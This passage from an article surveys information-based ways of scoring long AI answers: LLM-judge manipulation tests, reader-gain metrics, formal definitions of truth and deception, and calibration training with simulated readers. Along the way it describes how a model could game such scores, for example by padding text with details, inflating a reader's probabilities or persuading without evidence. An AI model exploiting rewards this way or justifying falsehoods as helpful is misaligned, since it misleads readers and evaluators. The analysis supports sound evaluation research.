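Their experiments used three datasets of peer reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions. They altered the candidates in two ways. Degradations remove content, for example by deleting every other sentence, compressing the text to a tenth of its length or replacing it with a response to another task. A metric fails a degradation test if its average score doesn't drop significantly. Manipulations, such as rephrasing, are meant to raise the score without adding content. A metric fails a manipulation test if its average score rises significantly.

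They compared three information-based metrics with four language models that graded each candidate against a reference. The last column is the rank correlation with human ratings, averaged over the four datasets for which they report it:

| Metric | Failed degradations (of 37) | Failed manipulations (of 30) | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement-level metric | 3 | 0 | 0.28 |
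| GEM | 5 | 7 | 0.30 |
| TVD-MI | 15 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 4 | 18 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini as judge | 5 | 19 | 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 5 | 20 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 10 | 26 | 0.42 |

The judges agreed best with people but were the easiest to manipulate. Making peer reviews more favourable raised the grades GPT-4o mini gave them by 1.1 to 1.7 standard deviations. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests as a judge. The statement-level metric failed none, even though the same model answered its yes/no questions. The difference must therefore come from the task, not the model's capability.

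Counting failures can make a noisy metric look better than it is, because a rise in score counts as a failure only if it is statistically significant. On the ICLR reviews, rephrasing raised GEM by 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05, so GEM failed. On a set of news summaries, adding empty sentences raised TVD-MI by 0.12, but the margin was 0.13, so TVD-MI passed. TVD-MI's scores are coarse in these tests because they were computed from a handful of yes/no answers per candidate. This noise also helps explain why TVD-MI missed so many degradations. The statement-level metric generally had smaller margins, which makes its results more convincing.

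TVD-MI also misses some errors because its judge only has to determine whether two reviews describe the same paper. On two of the three peer-review datasets, reversing a review's verdict from "accept" to "reject" left the score almost unchanged, since the review still described the same paper. The statement-level metric detected the reversal on all three datasets, because a review that recommends rejection doesn't support the statement that the paper deserves acceptance.

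One degradation may not have been a fair test of the judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote new responses from limited context, such as a paper's abstract or, for the question-answering datasets, the question alone. On medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the new answers 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals, which Xu and colleagues count as a failure. But a capable model can answer many medical questions from memory, and the originals were also machine-generated, so some of the new answers may have been better.

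All the alterations were fixed in advance. A model trained to score well on one of these metrics might find other alterations that work, and the study didn't test this.

### Errors in common

A high score on any of these metrics shows that the candidate agrees with the reference, and agreement on a mistake counts as much as agreement on a fact. In the example with yes/no questions, the reference was right 70% of the time. A candidate that is always right has only 0.12 bits of information per question about that reference, while one that copies the reference has a full bit, despite being wrong on 30% of the questions.

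Two models trained on similar data may both answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia, even if neither copies the other. This can happen even when candidate and reference are independent given the task, because if both models always answer "Sydney", then once the question is known, neither answer provides further information about the other. To treat agreement as evidence of truth, an evaluator needs the stronger assumption that the two models make their mistakes independently.

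In 2024, Xu and colleagues warned that if all the reference reviews came from GPT-4o, their method might unfairly rank GPT-4o first. They therefore require references that contain original human work. This helps less if people and models share misconceptions, or if the reviewers used a model to write their reviews.

Conversely, a true statement may earn no credit if it is missing from the reference. A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw that everyone else overlooked gets no credit. But padding a text with details from the source can earn credit if the reference also contains them. Robertson and Koyejo note that a candidate could exploit this by including as many specific details as possible, useful or not, and that they didn't test such an attack.

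An evaluator can detect some shared errors by marking the reference's statements as true or false by hand. Suppose 90 of 100 reference statements are true, and two candidates each support 60 of the 100. All 60 that the first candidate supports are true, but 8 of the 60 that the second supports are false. If the candidates do equally well on unrelated references, the statement-level metric gives them the same score, even though the second has repeated 8 of the reference's 10 false statements.

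## Scoring what a reader learns

Marking an answer's claims doesn't show whether anyone learned from them, and estimating shared information requires a reference answer. A third way to score a long answer is to test a reader. The evaluator picks questions with known answers and asks the reader for probabilities before and after reading. If the reader gives the true answer $y$ a probability of $q_0(y)$ before and $q_1(y)$ after, the reader's gain is

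$$G = \log_2 q_1(y) - \log_2 q_0(y)$$

We can score what a reader learns by how much reading lowers their log loss. Suppose someone reads the earlier paragraph about Marie Curie. Their probability that she was born in Warsaw rises from 0.25 to 0.8, a gain of 1.68 bits. The paragraph also wrongly attributes her 1903 prize to the discovery of radium, which lowers their probability for the correct reason from 0.4 to 0.1, a gain of −2 bits. The total gain on these two questions is −0.32 bits, even though four of the paragraph's five claims are true.

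For the four example systems, take a reader who starts at 0.5 on every claim and believes whatever probability the system gives:

| System | Mutual information | Average gain at face value |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Calibrated | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Overconfident | 0.531 | 0.323 |
| Inverted | 0.531 | −2.005 |

The reader gains 0.986 bits when Overconfident gives 0.99 to a true claim and loses 5.644 bits when the claim is false. The average is 0.9 × 0.986 − 0.1 × 5.644 = 0.323 bits.

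The split of log loss into entropy, information and a calibration penalty explains the difference between the columns. If the reader starts with the same probability $q_0$ for every claim, and gives probability $c_k$ to the claims in group $k$ after reading, then

$$\text{average gain} = I + D(\bar y \,\|\, q_0) - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,D(\bar y_k \,\|\, c_k)$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the reader's final probabilities and the outcomes. The first divergence is zero if the reader starts at the base rate. The gain then equals $I$ only if the reader interprets the output correctly, so that each $c_k$ matches the share of true claims in its group. A reader who knows Inverted's track record gains 0.531 bits from its outputs.

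A reader whose initial probabilities are wrong can gain more than the mutual information. If they start by giving every claim a probability of 0.9, Constant's 0.5 can't help them tell one claim from another, but it gives them an average gain of 0.737 bits because they learn the base rate.

### Truth as an increase in information

An informal proposal from an online discussion of truthful AI defines the truth value of a message as how much it increases the mutual information between the recipient's model of reality and reality itself. This value can be large, small or negative, and can differ between recipients.

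A recipient who updates correctly can't lose information on average, because their average gain is the conditional mutual information $I(X;Y \mid R)$, which is never negative. Here $X$ is the message and $R$ is what the recipient already knew. A single message can still mislead them, as when Calibrated gives 0.9 to a false claim. But if a source's messages have a negative truth value on average, the recipient must be making mistakes, such as trusting Inverted.

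Even then, mutual information is the wrong quantity. A reader who trusts Inverted comes to believe 0.1 about group A and 0.9 about group B. The mutual information between those beliefs and the outcomes is 0.531 bits, up from zero, so the definition gives Inverted's messages the same positive truth value as Calibrated's. The information in a reader's beliefs falls only if they discard knowledge, as when someone who could tell the two groups apart reads something that leaves them at 0.5 on everything. They can't lose more information than they had, but the proposal allows arbitrarily negative truth values. The reader's gain can be arbitrarily negative, and it fits the stated aim of helping people make better predictions, so it is the better way to make the proposal precise.

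The proposal also implies that a false statement can have a higher truth value than a true one. Its example is telling a small child who wouldn't understand a precise description that the Earth is a perfect sphere. Suppose the child starts with a probability of 0.5 for the right answer to each of ten questions about the Earth's shape. The statement raises that probability to 0.9 on nine of them, such as whether a ship can sail all the way around. It lowers the probability to 0.1 on the tenth, whether the poles are exactly as far from the centre as the equator is. The average gain is 0.53 bits per question.

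This shows that the statement was useful to the child, which isn't a good reason to call it true. Whether the Earth is a perfect sphere doesn't depend on who is listening. If truth were defined by usefulness to the listener, we couldn't describe a statement as both helpful and false, and a model could justify false statements by predicting that they will help people. The falsehood is also unnecessary here, because "The Earth is almost a perfect sphere" could produce the same nine gains without the loss on the tenth question, for an average of 0.76 bits. To capture both usefulness and truth, an evaluator can report the gain alongside the ordinary mark for each claim.

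### Deception as expected misinformation

A second informal proposal treats deception as misinformation in expectation. A speaker deceives a listener if the speaker expects the statement to make the listener more surprised by the truth, as the speaker understands it. In terms of the reader's gain, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{speaker}}\left[\log_2\frac{q_1(y)}{q_0(y)}\right] < 0$$

where the average uses the speaker's own probabilities. Suppose the speaker thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true, and the listener starts at 0.5. A remark that the speaker expects to move the listener to 0.2 has an expected gain of 0.9 × (−1.322) + 0.1 × 0.678 = −1.12 bits, so it is deceptive. It doesn't matter whether the remark is literally true, so the definition can cover cases like "He was never convicted of fraud". An honest mistake doesn't count, because the speaker expects it to help.

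A patient who describes strange symptoms to a cardiologist expects the doctor to end up closer to the truth, so the expected gain is positive. The patient also expects the doctor to become confident of some diagnosis that the patient has never considered. A simpler definition, that the speaker expects to move the listener's beliefs away from the speaker's own, would wrongly include this patient.

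But the definition is too lenient about exaggeration. If the speaker in the example moves the listener to 0.99, the expected gain is 0.323 bits. This is less than the 0.531 bits from honestly conveying 0.9, but the exaggeration doesn't count as deception because the gain is still positive. Withholding a crucial fact doesn't count either, because staying silent has a gain of zero. A stricter definition would compare a statement with the most informative thing the speaker could have said, rather than with silence.

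Applying the definition to a language model requires knowing what the model believes, the usual difficulty in measuring honesty. An evaluator who uses the facts in place of the model's beliefs measures how misinformed the listener becomes, whatever the cause. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) does this with a metric called belief misalignment, the discrepancy between a listener's beliefs after a message and the true state of the world. Because the metric depends only on the listener's final beliefs, the score can be poor even after a helpful message if the listener started out badly misinformed. The gain avoids this problem by subtracting the listener's score before the message.

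### Calibrating long answers through a reader

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of scoring long texts through a reader's forecasts. In the paper, a model is linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if its texts enable that reader to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. This definition converts all the claims and hedges in a paragraph, whether expressed as percentages or in words, into ordinary probabilities.

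A proper score can also serve as the reward in training. Band and colleagues reward the model with the logarithm of the probability that the reader assigns to the true answer after reading. They leave out the reader's probability before reading because the model's text can't change it, so it doesn't affect which text is best.

They trained Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, on prompts made from trivia questions. A typical prompt asks for a paragraph about a novel, identified only by a scene in which its young hero hides in an apple barrel. The first stage taught the model to express confidence at all. For each of 10,000 prompts, they sampled eight paragraphs and had Claude 2 merge them into one, with confidences based on how often each claim appeared. They then trained the model to write paragraphs like the merged ones.

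The second stage was reinforcement learning on the readers' forecasts. Claude 2 served as the reader, but it was too expensive to query at every step, so the researchers trained two smaller models to imitate it. One lists the possible answers in a paragraph and the other gives each a probability. These probabilities need not add up to 1, so the model being trained could have raised its reward by making every candidate look certain. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted $\lambda|1-Z|$ from the reward, where $Z$ is the total and $\lambda = 5$. Inflating the total from 1 to $Z$ can add at most $\ln Z$ to the best expected score, which is less than $Z-1$, so any $\lambda$ above 1 makes the penalty larger than the gain.

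They compared the result with the same base model trained by reinforcement learning to include the correct answer in its paragraphs, without expressing confidence. In the table, accuracy is how often the reader's likeliest answer is correct, and ECE uses the reader's probability for that answer. The last row is different, because it covers individual claims in biographies:

| Test and reader | Accuracy, factuality training | Accuracy, both stages | ECE, factuality training | ECE, first stage | ECE, both stages |
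|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Trivia, human | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| School science, simulated | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Biomedicine, simulated | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Biographies, by claim | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Most of the improvement over factuality training is less impressive than it looks, because the evaluation with a simulated reader assigned 100% confidence to any model that expressed none. Such a model's ECE is its error rate, and adding "I am 63% sure" to every trivia paragraph would have removed almost all of that calibration error. The improvement from the first stage to the second and the wide range of confidences that the final model expressed are more informative. On biomedical questions, though, readers' confidence was still off by 34 percentage points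 on average.

Band and colleagues do not report log loss for these tests, because readers sometimes gave the true answer a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite. The published results therefore show how calibrated the readers were, but not their average gain.

The biographies tested whether the training transferred to a task it hadn't included. Claude 2 checked the claims against Wikipedia and assigned each a confidence, using a table from a study of how people interpret phrases like "likely" (0.75) and "doubtful" (0.1). Band and colleagues attribute the model's advantage in accuracy over factuality training to a larger share of vague claims, which are easier to get right, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the model had more factual knowledge.

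In the test with human readers, crowdworkers read paragraphs about 1,008 questions, but they could see the correct answer while reporting how confident the paragraph would make them. The instructions also told them to read literally and, like the simulated reader, to ignore what they already knew. The researchers removed the labels of five of the 15 selected workers because they agreed poorly with Claude 2, which makes human and simulated readers look more alike. Even so, the correlation between human and simulated readers' confidences was only 0.63 for the final model. The experiment shows that people can roughly extract the intended probabilities, most of which the text stated as percentages, but it doesn't show what they would have come to believe.

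### The gain as a training reward

Later work on calibrating long answers hasn't always kept the reader. *LoVeC* (2025) also trains models by reinforcement learning to express confidence throughout a long text, but it relies on the established methods of checking facts. The gain itself has spread further as a reward for other tasks, usually with a language model as the reader:

| Source | What the reader receives | Comparison |
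|---|---|---|
| *RLP* (2025) | The model's own reasoning | Predicting the next token without reasoning |
| *IG-Search* (2026) | Documents from a search | Random documents |
| *InfoMem* (2026) | The model's notes on a long text | No notes |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) | A user's reply to a question | No reply |

The last of these uses Bayes' rule to give the gain a second interpretation. If $g$ is what the user really wants, $a$ is the reply, and asking the question reveals nothing by itself, then

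$$\log\frac{P(g \mid a)}{P(g)} = \log\frac{P(a \mid g)}{P(a)}$$

A reply is therefore informative if users with that goal are much more likely to give it than users in general. "Yes, please" has a low gain if almost anyone would have said it.

*IG-Search* states that its reward "is not a Shannon information gain", because it is calculated for one answer at a time. Averaging the reward over many answers isn't enough to make it mutual information, since the model may misinterpret what it reads. When a model acts as its own reader, it can also gain from notes that nobody else would understand, which is acceptable for notes to itself but not for an answer to a person.

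### Choosing the questions

A text's gain depends on which questions the evaluator asks. False claims and useful facts that don't bear on those questions leave the gain unchanged. A writer who knows the questions can also tailor the text to them. Band and colleagues derived each prompt from the question they later asked, so the paragraphs were nearly always about the question's subject.

Hiding the question from the writer makes the test harder. In *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026), four language models each wrote notes on 240 reading passages without seeing the question, then answered a multiple-choice question on each passage from their notes alone. The models answered between 58% and 71% of the questions correctly.

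For *KnowledgeGain* (2026), Soós, Jiang and Wu wrote six questions about each of 30 scientific papers, from true-or-false questions to ones that require inference. Thirty students answered them before and after reading the paper's abstract, a news article about it or a social media post. Scores started below 20% and rose to a median of about 80% with news articles and 78% with abstracts, while the posts helped much less. The questions were based on the abstracts, so the abstracts contained or implied every answer. News articles did as well despite this disadvantage, but the questions didn't test anything they explained that the abstracts left out.

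This metric is the change in the share of correct answers, so it needs no probabilities, but it misses some learning. A student who moves from a wrong answer to "I don't know" has a gain of zero, although giving up a mistaken belief is progress. The log-probability gain would usually be positive in this case.

Another option is to let the reader choose the questions. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) has a language model take the place of the person who requested the work, list the questions that person would need answered to understand the reply, and look for a passage that answers each one. On a test set of 300 replies, 68% of the gaps it found overlapped with a passage that at least one human annotator had marked. This method measures only whether a reply is understandable, so a clearly written falsehood can pass.

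### Simulated and human readers

Using people is expensive, but a language model is a poor substitute without adjustment. Soós and colleagues found that a model told to act like a student answered too many questions correctly and never chose "I don't know". Their improved version reads the article, writes down what a student might remember, and uses that to give a probability for each option. After they tuned it to the students' responses, its answers matched the students' well on news articles and abstracts, but its answers before reading were still too accurate. This makes a text look less useful than it is, because the simulated reader has less room to improve.

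Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the choice of reader matters. They trained a Qwen model to write hints that help people judge whether a short text came from a person or an AI. They first collected 21,263 human judgements. With hints from untrained models, people were right only 51.3% of the time. They used these judgements to build a simulator that predicts how people will judge a text, and rewarded each hint by the log probability the simulator assigned to the correct judgement. For comparison, they trained a second hint-writing model using a simulator built from a language model's judgements.

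In an experiment with 693 new participants, people were right an estimated 63.7% of the time with hints from the first version and 55.1% with hints from the second. The language model that had stood in for people was right 76.4% of the time. It probably recognised AI text without needing the hints, so training on its judgements couldn't show which hints people need. With hints from a third version, trained on hints that a language model preferred, people were right only 51.0% of the time, so hints that seem good to a judge may not help people decide.

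Simulated readers are also inconsistent. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) studies how extra news articles can make a language model's forecasts less accurate. In that study, a small Qwen model's probabilities differed by 0.06 on average between two runs with the same articles. A difference of that size changes the gain by about 0.16 bits near 0.5, but by 1.3 bits when the probability falls from 0.10 to 0.04. The study also gives the forecaster neutral articles as a placebo, to separate the effect of misleading content from the effect of reading any extra article on the subject. An evaluator measuring gain can likewise repeat each run and include neutral articles.

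### Prior knowledge and persuasion

Readers who already know a subject have little to gain, so the same text scores lower with experts. Soós and colleagues also calculate a normalised gain, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. A reader who goes from 20% to 80% correct and one who goes from 80% to 95% both get 0.75. The experiments with Llama 2 7B instead told readers to ignore what they already knew. This avoids the problem only if readers can ignore their knowledge, and it removes people's main defence against a false claim.

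The gain doesn't depend on why a reader changed their mind. Suppose a model gives no evidence but writes so confidently that readers move to 0.99 on every claim. If 90% of the claims are true and readers start at 0.5, the average gain is 0.323 bits, the same as Overconfident's. If readers start at the base rate of 0.9, the average gain is −0.21 bits. Persuasion without evidence can therefore look like teaching when most of the claims are true and readers start out too sceptical. Evaluators can detect this by starting readers at the base rate or by testing equal numbers of true and false claims.

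Those precautions don't help when a model steers readers selectively towards the right answer. The hints in the experiment on AI text never included a verdict, but their wording could imply one. Shu and colleagues describe a post whose writer is "pumped but pretty nervous". A hint that calls this phrase a neatly balanced emotional contrast suggests that an AI wrote it, while one that calls it informal emotive language suggests that a person did. Participants may have learned what to look for, or they may have picked up the model's opinion from its phrasing, and the gain would be the same. An evaluator could find out which by testing the participants afterwards on new texts without hints.
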